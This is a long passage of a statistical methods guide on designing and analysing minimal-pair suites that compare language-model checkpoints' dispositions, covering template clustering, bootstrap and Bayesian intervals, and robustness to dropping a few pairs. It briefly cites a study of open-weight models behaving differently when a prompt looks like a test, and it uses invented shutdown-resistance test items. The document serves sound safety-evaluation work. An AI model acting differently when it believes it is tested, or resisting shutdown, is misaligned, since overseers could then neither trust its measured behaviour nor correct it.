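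These shares are for an average over three models, and averaging divides the question-by-model part by three. For a single model, that part would be about 44 percent as large as the variance in difficulty. Ignoring the randomness of sampled answers, two models' scores would then have a correlation of about 0.7, and pairing would remove about 70 percent of the variance of their difference.

The share of variance due to prompts depends on which prompts the tester counts as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a single letter, because many of the replies broke off before the answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share from 2.7 to 70 percent. A careless paraphrase of a minimal pair could similarly inflate the share, for example by making one text ungrammatical.

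Differences in format can also change the ranking of models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer through a harness, the software that supplies their instructions and tools. Messing reanalysed 17 models under six harnesses and found that models' scores varied around the values predicted from the model's average and the harness's average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The corresponding standard deviation for the gap between two models under one harness is about 5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also accounted for the tasks and the harness separated none. Format variance is probably smaller in a minimal-pair suite, because harnesses differ far more than two phrasings of a sentence do, but adding pairs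 cannot reduce this kind of error.

### Small suites and partial pooling

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a method for evaluations that are too expensive to run at scale, including some with fewer than 20 data points. The method fits mixed-effects models by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a distribution of the values the analyst considered plausible before seeing the data. This gives a range of plausible values for every quantity in the model, including the random slopes.

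The main benefit for small groups is partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls it more strongly when the group has less data. Suppose a suite has 20 pairs for each of ten dispositions. The average gap between two checkpoints is 4 points, and the true gaps vary across dispositions with a standard deviation of 5 points. On the deception pairs, the observed gap is 20 points with a standard error of 11. Partial pooling would estimate the deception gap at about 7 points, because most of the excess over the average is probably due to chance.

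Such estimates are more accurate on average than the raw gaps, but they can hide a change confined to one disposition. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest fell by about 18 points while the average over seven traits barely changed. Partial pooling would have pulled the self-interest estimate towards that average, so a safety tester looking for isolated changes should report the raw gap as well.

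Partial pooling also adds no information about the average gap. With 20 pairs and large differences between them, the interval stays wide unless the prior narrows it, in which case the conclusion depends partly on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues say their method gives stable estimates even with so little data, though a stable estimate can still have a wide interval. For conventional tests such as the *t*-test, by contrast, their rule of thumb is at least 20 to 30 data points per group.

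### Measuring the item variance in a pilot

It is unclear whether any base-model disposition suite has published its item variance, but readers can sometimes estimate it roughly from other figures. For Llama, Kaplan's 30 questions could detect drifts of about 8 to 11 points, which implies that measured drift had a standard deviation of 16 to 21 points across questions. That standard deviation includes the randomness of sampled replies, so it can't be used to plan a suite scored by likelihood.

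A pilot gives a better answer. The invented results below match the earlier example.

1. Write 40 scenarios with three wordings each, and score them on two checkpoints about as far apart in training as those in the planned comparison.
2. Subtract A's margin from B's on each of the 120 pairs.
3. Compute the variance of the three differences within each scenario, and average it over the scenarios. This is the wording variance, here 1.0.
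4. Average the three differences for each scenario, and compute the variance of the 40 averages, here 0.83.
5. Subtract a third of the wording variance, because the averages still contain that much of it. The remainder is the slope variance, here 0.5.

With three wordings per scenario, detecting a difference of 0.3 would take 7.85 × 0.83 / 0.3², or about 73 scenarios. But forty scenarios give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the differences follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the number needed is about 49 to 120, and a cautious tester would plan for the upper part of that range.

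In a small pilot, the last step can give zero or a negative number. This means the pilot was too small to detect variation in the slopes, not that the slopes are equal. Software can fail in the same way without a clear warning. Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed-effects model to simulated yes-or-no data with real but weak clustering, and the program returned variances of zero.

Some planning tools take each variance as a share of the total. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* calculates these shares for a psychology experiment in which the item intercepts had a variance of 1,900 and the item slopes only 19.9. The items differed greatly in their average scores, but the treatment effect was almost the same for all of them, much like the pairs in the first suite at the start of this section. A pilot on two checkpoints would show whether the same is true of disposition pairs.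 If it is, a small suite will be enough.

The pilot also helps a tester decide how many wordings to write. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number per scenario is

*K* = √(cost of a scenario / cost of a wording × wording variance / slope variance)

If devising a scenario, before writing out any pairs, takes eight times as much work as writing one wording, the variances above give √(8 × 1.0/0.5), or four wordings per scenario. If the two take equal work, the formula gives 1.4, so the tester should write one or two wordings per scenario and put the remaining effort into new scenarios.

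## Do pairs from one template count as separate evidence?

Testers who need several hundred pairs seldom write each one by hand. They usually use a template, a sentence with slots that a program fills from lists of words. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, a collection of pairs that test English grammar, this way. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set covers one contrast, such as that between "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A program filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Warstadt and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that 1,000 pairs per set is enough to limit random noise.

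The same method would produce a disposition suite in minutes. Here is an invented template:

- The [operator] said she would switch the [machine] off at [time]. At [time] the [machine] accepted / resisted the shutdown.

A template with ten options each for the operator, the machine and the time gives 1,000 pairs, but every pair contrasts the same two verbs in the same kind of scene. If further training makes the word "resisted" slightly more probable in general, the margin decreases for all 1,000 pairs, and counting them separately would treat that one change as 1,000 pieces of evidence.

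### What a thousand pairs from one template can show

The number of independent observations depends on the claim. The pairs provide many for a claim about this template with other words in its slots, but little more than one for a claim about accepting shutdown in general. Even for the first claim, they provide fewer than 1,000, because each word appears in 100 pairs.

Four of BLiMP's sets test when a sentence may leave out a phrase, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". The language models more or less succeeded when the faulty sentence kept a phrase it should have dropped, but failed when it dropped one it should have kept. A tester with only one of these sets could have concluded either that the models grasped the rule or that they didn't, and more pairs from the same template would not have revealed the mistake. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise judging a model's grasp of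 a grammatical concept only from several sets.

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues object that the pairs within a set all have essentially the same structure. They wrote simple rules that use the order and presence of words but no knowledge of grammar. These rules picked the right sentence 84 percent of the time on average, and every time on 14 of the 67 sets. For instance, in the sets on subject-verb agreement, the noun that the verb must agree with always comes first. A disposition suite would have the same problem if a template's aligned text always contained the more common verb.

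Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also criticise the odd sentences that templates produce, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues accept these because both sentences in a pair are equally odd, but Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that oddness may interact with the contrast under test. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a suite for Tatar, describes a trade-off between scale and quality, since pairs written by hand or taken from real texts are more natural but harder to produce in bulk.

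Each extra pair from one template still adds some information, because new words in the same structure change a model's score. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a hand-built collection with eight sentences for each of 519 sentence types. Within a type, the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for human ratings.

### The intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

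The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike the pairs in a cluster are. For templates it is

correlation = variance between templates / (variance between templates + variance within templates)

It is 0 if two pairs from one template are no more alike than two pairs from different templates, and 1 if all pairs from a template give the same result. The statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct survey results, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Kish's design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With *m* pairs per template, it is

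design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one template's *m* results. This variance equals the *m* individual variances plus a covariance for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered combinations of two different results. Each covariance equals the correlation times the variance of one result. The design effect is the total divided by *m* times the variance of one result, which is what the total would be if the pairs were independent.

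Suppose the 200 pairs in the running example came from 20 templates of ten pairs each, with a correlation of 0.2 between pairs from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 200 pairs provide about as much information as 71 independent pairs. The standard error of B's 6-point lead rises from 3.6 to 6.0 points, and the confidence interval runs from about −6 to +18. The minimum detectable effect grows from 10 to about 17 points.

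To detect a 6-point gap, the tester needs 559 × 2.8 ≈ 1,565 pairs, or about 157 templates with ten pairs each. The table shows other ways to reach the same power.

| Pairs per template | Design effect | Templates needed | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 559 | 559 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 336 | 672 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 157 | 1,570 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 121 | 6,050 |
| 1,000 | 200.8 | 113 | 113,000 |

The tester needs at least 112 templates, however many pairs each one produces. A suite with BLiMP's dimensions, 67 templates of 1,000 pairs each, would have only 58 percent power. Extra pairs from the same template, like extra wordings of the same scenario, can raise power only up to a limit.

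When templates have different numbers of pairs, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average number for *m*. That works only if the sizes are fairly similar. If 19 templates supply 5 pairs each and one supplies 105, the average is 10, but the large template dominates the score. A safer value for *m* is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is 57.5, which gives a design effect of 12.3 instead of 2.8.

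### Scores and differences cluster differently

Most published correlations describe the scores of a single model, and they vary widely. The highest come from near-repetitions. *GYROval* ran each of its 225 scenarios 30 times per model, and treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. This factor is almost exactly √30, so the repeats added almost no information. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is 0.90, so the whole test provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions.

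A comparison of two checkpoints depends on how strongly the differences between their scores are correlated within a template. Taking differences removes any effect the template has on both checkpoints equally. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, reports an overall design effect of 5.9 for its main outcome. It corrects for clustering when comparing groups of prompts but warns against doing so when comparing models. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answered the same prompts, so the correction would go in the wrong direction.

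Paired differences can still cluster. Kotawala measured their correlation within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, for nine comparisons of models with neighbouring ranks. The median correlation was 0.001 and the highest was 0.036. Each subject has about 859 questions, so even these small correlations produced design effects from 1.0 to 31.5. With a correlation of 0.036, 1,000 pairs from one template would be equivalent to 27 independent pairs. Pairs from one template share far more text than questions in one exam subject do, so their correlations are probably higher.

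To find the correlation, a tester has to know which pairs belong together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the prompts in safety tests typically come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, but a suite written by a language model may have no labels showing which prompts share a source. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds groups by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for prompts that lie close together. Every benchmark it examined, including HarmBench, showed signs of clustering. Prompts with similar meanings can still get different scores, so a tester should also compute the correlation of the paired differences within the groups.

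The right cluster is the largest unit whose members share a source. GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems, has 250 templates derived from only 100 original questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) first split the templates into a pilot set and a test set, then noticed that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test set through other templates. Likewise, if three shutdown templates are variants of one scenario, the scenario is the cluster.

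Researchers don't need to treat topics as clusters if the topics appear in fixed proportions, as when a suite's specification sets the share of laboratory, factory and hospital scenes. Qiu grouped the problems in a mathematics test by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40, but ordinary confidence intervals worked well once every sample contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

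### Clustered standard errors

A tester can also compute the standard error directly, without estimating a correlation. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a comparison of two checkpoints, it works like this:

1. Subtract the average paired difference from the paired difference on each pair.
2. Add up the results within each template.
3. Square each template's total, and add the squares.
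4. Take the square root, and divide by the number of pairs.

In the running example, the average difference is 0.06. Suppose that on one template of ten pairs, only B favours the aligned text on three pairs, and the checkpoints agree on the other seven. The deviations from the average add up to 3 × 0.94 − 7 × 0.06, or 2.4, so the template contributes 2.4², or 5.76, to the sum used for the clustered standard error. Ten independent pairs with the same results would contribute 2.68, the sum of their separate squares. If each checkpoint is instead ahead on one pair, the deviations largely cancel, and the template contributes 0.36 instead of 2.04. If most templates resemble the first one, the clustered standard error exceeds the ordinary one.

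Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for single Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. The effect of clustering may therefore be large or negligible, and a tester cannot tell which without checking.

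If every template has the same number of pairs, a paired *t*-test on the template averages gives nearly the same result. *DiagnosticIQ* did this for its rules and found no significant difference within any of its four closest pairs of top models. The *t*-test also allows somewhat for a small number of templates by raising the critical value from 1.96 to 2.09 with 20 templates and to 2.26 with ten.

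### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates error by repeatedly resampling the data. Philipp Koehn applied a paired version to machine translation in 2004, because the usual translation score is not a simple average over sentences and so has no simple standard error. In 2012, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein studied how the method's results on several language tasks depend on the size of the gain, the size of the test set and the similarity of the systems.

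For the running example, with 200 independent pairs, the steps are:

1. Record the paired difference on each of the 200 pairs.
2. Draw 200 pairs at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37 percent will not appear at all.
3. Average the differences in this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is a 95 percent confidence interval.

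The gap is significant if the interval excludes zero. Here the interval runs from about −1 to +13, matching the formula. Each draw keeps A's and B's scores on a pair together, so the method preserves the benefit of pairing. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the method's false alarm rate stayed within about one percentage point of the intended 5 percent, and its power matched that of the ordinary McNemar test.

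For clustered pairs, the tester changes step 2 by drawing 20 templates at random with replacement and taking all ten pairs from each template drawn. The interval then widens to roughly −6 to +18. Drawing single pairs would break up the templates and give the narrow interval again, no matter how many times the tester resampled. The *evalci* library has a function that resamples whole clusters.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula gives the same answer with less work. The bootstrap is more useful for other summaries, such as the median margin or the ratio of two checkpoints' average margins.

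### Intervals that are too narrow

Both the usual formula and the bootstrap can understate the error in small suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated yes-or-no tests of 3 to 100 items with known true scores. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for averages of many items. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. The shortfall was larger with fewer items, and the bootstrap did no better.

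The problem is easiest to see when a score is near its limit. Both base models in Brazilek and Dunn's test favoured the aligned ending on 48 of 50 items, for which the usual formula gives an interval from 91 to 101 percent. If a model had favoured it on all 50, the interval would have had zero width. A bootstrap interval would also have had zero width, because every sample would consist of identical results.

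For a single preference rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed one. For an observed rate of 48 out of 50, it runs from 87 to 99 percent. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally plausible. Here it gives the same range to the nearest percentage point. Each takes one or two lines of code.

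Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs is harder, because the Wilson interval covers only one rate. If two checkpoints agree on all 30 pairs, the paired formula gives a gap of zero with a standard error of zero, although they could still disagree on nearly 10 percent of such pairs. In the simulations, intervals from the paired formula and the bootstrap were much too narrow for small samples. A Bayesian model that estimates both rates and the correlation between them was accurate.

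With clustered data, even Miller's clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow in small samples. The only accurate method was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate and these rates vary around an overall one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* prefers the same kind of model, the beta-binomial, to putting an effective number of items into an ordinary formula, which it calls only a rough approximation.

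The simulations gave the Bayesian methods an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from the same distributions that those methods assume, which guarantees that the Bayesian intervals are correct on average. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. The shortfall of the usual intervals is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and it is smaller for rates near the middle. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works with thousands of items, and decline to name a number below which it fails.

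Their results concern yes-or-no scores. Margins are almost never exactly equal, so an interval for the average margin does not shrink to zero width. A *t*-test on a few dozen margins is usually adequate unless some are extreme.

### Few templates: the bootstrap and mixed models

When pairs are clustered by template, the number of templates limits the accuracy of the estimate more than the number of pairs does. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic and varied how many templates they came from, then compared a small mathematics model's scores on 1,000 such draws with its score on the full collection.

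| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary intervals missed the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates helped a lot, but ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. A similar experiment used 40 programming tasks, all from one software project. The cluster bootstrap's intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

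The correlation between mathematics problems from the same template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten problems from each of ten templates. The standard deviation should then be 2.8 times as large as with one problem from each of 100 templates, but it was 3.5 times as large. The difference comes from the finite population correction, since 100 templates were a large share of the 250 available. The ratio of 2.8 is the appropriate one for a tester who wants to generalise to new templates.

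These figures describe one model's score. The gap between two checkpoints on the same ten templates may vary less.

A mixed-effects model assumes that the templates' departures from the average gap follow a bell curve. The bootstrap doesn't assume a particular shape, but it needs enough templates to represent the population. A mixed model can also account for several groupings at once, for example when the same verbs recur across templates. A bootstrap over templates treats templates as independent even when they share verbs.

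Neither method works well with very few templates. The bootstrap interval is too narrow, and a mixed model may estimate the variance between templates as zero, in which case it treats all pairs as independent. Different methods can also give different results. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 replies each. For one effect on harmful replies, the ordinary regression gave a *p*-value of 0.025, and a bootstrap over items gave 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5 percent of the resamples, but a few resamples had too few harmful replies to give stable standard errors. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result. With only 20 items, leaving the question open would be more cautious.

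Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating the correlation from other data and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. With a pilot of 15 original questions, this raised coverage to between 93 and 98 percent on the concentrated samples of mathematics problems. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

Someone who follows a training run may already have such data, since the paired differences between earlier checkpoints show how strongly results from the same template correlate. But this correlation can vary between models. Across 129 systems that attempted the programming tasks, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. A careful tester would use a value from the upper part of the range found in earlier comparisons.

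### Which method to use

The table assumes a comparison of two checkpoints unless it says otherwise. The limits on the number of templates are approximate.

| Data | Method |
|---|---|
| Several hundred separate scenarios | Ordinary paired standard error, or McNemar's test for yes-or-no scores |
| A small suite of separate scenarios, yes-or-no scores | Exact McNemar test, or a paired Bayesian interval |
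| One checkpoint's preference rate on a small suite | Wilson interval |
| 50 or more templates | Clustered standard error, or a bootstrap over templates if the summary is not an average |
| 10 to 50 templates | *t*-test on template averages, with the correlation from earlier data as a check |
| Templates that share verbs, formats or other parts | Mixed-effects model with a term for each grouping |
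| Fewer than 10 templates | Ordinary interval, widened with a correlation from earlier data, until the tester can write more templates |
| One template | No interval for any claim beyond that template |

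## Can a handful of pairs decide the result?

Even when every pair describes a separate scenario, a few of them can produce the whole difference between two checkpoints. The standard error does not reveal this, because a moderate change on many pairs and a huge change on five can give the same average difference and the same variance across pairs.

### Extreme margins and close counts

In this invented example, checkpoints A and B score 200 pairs. B's margin is 12 nats higher than A's on five pairs and equal to A's on the other 195. (A nat is the unit of natural log-probabilities, and a rise of 12 nats makes the aligned text about 160,000 times more probable relative to its opposite.) The average difference is 5 × 12 / 200, or 0.3 nats, the same as if every margin had risen by 0.3. The preference rate rises by at most 2.5 percentage points, and not at all if A already favoured the aligned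 text on those five pairs.

The average difference is also significant, with a standard error of 0.13 and a *t* of about 2.3. Jumps of 6 or 100 nats would give the same *t*, because a larger jump raises the average and its standard error by the same factor. When *k* pairs jump equally and the rest don't change, *t* is slightly more than √*k*. One extreme pair therefore gives a *t* of about 1 and can't produce a significant result, but four can. If the five pairs came from one template, a clustered standard error would treat them as a single observation, and *t* would fall to about 1.

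One extreme pair can still hide a real difference. Suppose 199 margins rise by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a *t* of 2.8. If the margin on the 200th pair falls by 25 nats, the average rise drops to 0.17 and *t* drops to 1.1.

Shifts this large can happen without a change in the model's dispositions. If the model becomes 20 percent more confident about all text between the two checkpoints, a margin of 60 grows by 12, but a margin of 0.5 grows by only 0.1. A large shift may also occur because one text in a pair closely resembles a document that the model was trained on between the checkpoints.

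Every pair counts equally in a preference rate, so a few pairs can change the result when the count is close. Suppose A and B disagree on 266 of 1,000 pairs, with B ahead on 150 and A on 116. McNemar's test gives a *z* of about 2.1, which is significant. If three of B's 150 pairs are removed, *z* falls to 1.91 and the result is no longer significant. Putting A ahead would require removing 35 of B's pairs, one more than B's net lead of 34. The share of pairs that must be removed to reverse a preference gap is about the same as the gap itself, which is 3.4 points here.

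### The dropping test

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a general way to find such pairs for studies in economics. Applied to a test suite, it has four steps:

1. Analyse all the pairs, and choose a conclusion to challenge, such as "B's average margin is higher than A's".
2. Estimate each pair's influence, which is how fast the result changes as that pair's weight shrinks from 1.
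3. Remove the most influential pairs, one after another, until the estimates predict that the conclusion will change.
4. Repeat the full analysis without those pairs to see whether it really does.

For an average paired difference, the tester only has to sort the pairs by their differences and remove the largest first. The estimates in step 2 are useful for more complicated analyses, such as mixed-effects models, where trying every subset is impractical. With 400 data points there are more than a billion ways to drop four, and trying them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

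Step 4 rules out false alarms, but the method can still miss a fragile result, because several points may matter a great deal together even when each seems to matter little alone. The estimates also become unreliable when the method has to remove many points. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023), which applies the method to gene data, argues that a result that holds until that many points are removed is no cause for concern.

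Broderick and colleagues distinguish between a result losing significance, changing sign, and becoming significant in the opposite direction. In the example with 1,000 pairs, these changes require removing 3, 35 and 62 pairs respectively. In one of their real cases, Oregon allocated places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, by lottery. People who gained insurance reported about 1.6 more days of good physical health a month. Removing 20 of roughly 21,000 people made this difference non-significant, removing 87 reversed its sign, and removing 164 made the reversed difference significant.

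In a study of small loans in Mexico, one household out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on business profits. With all households included, the estimate was −4.55 dollars per two weeks with a standard error of 5.88, which is not significant. Without that household, the estimate was +0.4 dollars and the standard error fell to 3.19, so the household had accounted for about 70 percent of the estimate's variance. Removing 15 households made the estimated effect positive and significant.

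Dropping fewer than four pairs cannot reverse the sign of a significant average difference, unless the suite has only a dozen or so pairs. This follows from a bound that Broderick and colleagues derive on how far removing a given share of the data can move an estimate. The five-pair example is close to this minimum. If its differences had followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, reversing the sign would have taken about 16 pairs. A tester can compare the actual count with the bell-curve count to see whether a few pairs dominate the average or the gap is simply small.

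### Two votes out of 57,477

The best-known case among language models is *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, by Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025). They applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and to similar rankings. A statistical model turns the votes into a strength score for each language model. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change which model ranked first, and how often the leader stayed first when they removed 1 percent of the votes at random.

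| Ranking | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes | Leader survives random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% of trials |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the models in first and second place, which were both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the same version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets have a large influence on a strength score.

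The result was this fragile mainly because the two versions were almost tied. When Huang and colleagues left out every vote involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. They credit MT-bench's stability to its 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so a wider gap between the top two could explain its stability just as well.

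Every minimal pair counts equally toward a preference rate, so no pair can have the outsized influence of an upset. Two pairs could change the order of two checkpoints only if one led by a net two pairs or fewer, which no careful tester would call a difference. The finding is a better warning about average margins, because a single pair's influence on them has no upper limit.

### Fragile significance and fragile size

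As a check on significance, the test only restates the *p*-value. It removes the pairs that most favour a result, so any result just past the threshold will lose significance. In the example with 1,000 pairs, dropping three lowers B's lead only from 3.4 points to 3.1, and the lower end of the confidence interval was already close to zero.

A few pairs can just as easily overturn a non-significant result. In the running example, B is ahead on 32 pairs and A on 20, which is not a significant difference. Dropping two of A's pairs makes it significant (*z* = 1.98). Broderick and colleagues show that for any fixed share of the data, however small, removing the right points will make a non-significant result significant if the sample is large enough.

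A few pairs can account for most or all of the average difference. In the first example, dropping three of the five extreme pairs cuts it by more than half, and dropping all five leaves nothing. Confidence intervals don't show this dependence. The tester can claim only that B differs from A on those five texts, not on shutdown scenarios in general. A tester should therefore report how many pairs must be dropped to halve the difference and how many to reverse its sign. Reporting how many must be dropped to remove significance adds little.

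In a large suite, a small percentage of the pairs can be far more than a handful. If B leads by 1 point on 20,000 pairs, dropping about 200 pairs that favour B, or 1 percent of the suite, reverses the sign. None of those pairs has to be faulty or extreme. Broderick and colleagues find that adding data does not remove this sensitivity, because it depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the data. The reversal still shows that the lead could vanish if another author wrote slightly fewer scenarios of the kind that favours B.

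### What audits of bias suites found

How much a pair influences the result doesn't show whether the pair is faulty, so someone has to read the pairs to find out how common faulty ones are. The most thorough audits have examined social bias suites, which closely resemble disposition suites. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both give a model two similar sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and measure how often the model assigns that sentence a higher probability.

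In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) drew up a list of flaws and checked 100 randomly chosen pairs from each set against it. For Winogender, which tests how systems interpret pronouns, they checked all 120 templates.

| Suite | Pairs | Without any listed flaw | With at most basic slips, such as spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
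| StereoSet, between sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The figures are rough because they come from samples of 100. The true share of sound pairs in CrowS-Pairs, for example, could be as low as 1 percent or as high as 8 percent. Even so, most pairs in both large suites have flaws that proofreading would not fix. Crowdworkers wrote those suites, unlike Winogender, which researchers wrote.

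Some of the flaws are in the idea behind a pair. One item contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one, which has little to do with harmful stereotypes. Other flaws distort the probabilities directly. In "The construction worker's wheelbarrow / wheelchair got stuck in the gravel", nearly any model will give "wheelbarrow" the higher probability, whatever it has learned about disability. Testing A and B on the same item cancels part of this distortion. But if B's training data contains more text about building sites than A's, the margin will shift, and the tester will record a change in bias.

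The original quality checks had produced very different results. According to *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced the suite, crowdworkers approved 80 percent of a sample of its pairs and 62 percent of a sample from StereoSet. But they mainly checked whether each pair contained a stereotype, and a pair can pass that check while comparing two unrelated things. A generator that reviews its own shutdown pairs only for the presence of the trait would miss the same flaw.

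Blodgett and colleagues did not measure how much the flaws affect scores. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They repaired or removed faulty gender items in the two suites, which reduced the number of items from 462 to 410, and compared how the suites ranked about 20 models and model variants. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.33 to 0.45. It reached 0.67 when they also gave equal weight to four kinds of stereotype, such as personality traits and physical characteristics. With so few models, the first increase could easily be chance. The second increase suggests that the mix of topics may matter more than faulty pairs do.

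Results from sound pairs can also depend on details of wording. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) altered two bias tests in ways that should not matter. One test asks whether "The man bought a bagel" follows from "The doctor bought a bagel". When they negated the verb in both sentences, one model's measured bias fell from 41.6 to 13.4, and its rank relative to another model changed. On the other test, Winogender, the language system SpanBERT showed less bias than a small question-answering model with the original sentences, but more after they added a clause or adjective in certain places.

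These tests depend on a model's skill at inference or at interpreting pronouns, so plain likelihood scoring may be less sensitive. But Selvam and colleagues changed every sentence in the same way, and removing extreme pairs does not protect against an effect that all the pairs share.

### Plots of individual pairs

Looking at the pairs one by one is the easiest remedy. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis argue that psychologists who report only an average over their materials are unlikely to notice a confound. In *Stimulus Plots*, a blog post about the same work, Simonsohn (2025) instead charts the effect for each item in order of size. A line on the chart shows how much the effects would vary by chance if every item had the same true effect.

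One example is a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. On average, people were more willing to reveal intentional acts, but nearly half of the 20 stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or accidentally while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the secret to get him help, which is a different reason from the one under study.

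An average effect near zero can be just as misleading. In another study, people chose Black partners about equally often whether the photograph showed an expansive or a constricted pose (22 and 23 percent). Yet the pose changed the result for individual photographs by 12.7 points on average, raising it for some and lowering it for others.

A tester can draw the same chart from paired differences without any extra scoring. To draw the line for chance variation, the tester needs several wordings of each scenario, because likelihood scores have no sampling noise. In a suite of 1,000 pairs, the tester can label and read only the twenty or so at each end. But people are good at inventing explanations for whatever they find at the extremes, so the tester needs to test any explanation on new pairs.

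Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough, because researchers should aim to learn why an effect occurs rather than how large it is on average. But a claim about how often a model accepts shutdown across many situations is a claim about an average, and ten pairs are too few to estimate it.

### Averages that limit extreme pairs

Other remedies change the summary statistic to the median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle paired difference. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the differences at each end, say the largest and smallest 10 percent, and averages the rest. The table shows both for three invented changes in a suite of 200 pairs.

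| Change from A to B | Mean | Median | 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 margins rise by 12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 margins rise by 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| All 200 margins rise by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both summaries ignore the five extreme pairs. But the median also misses a moderate change on a fifth of the suite, which a safety tester would probably want to know about.

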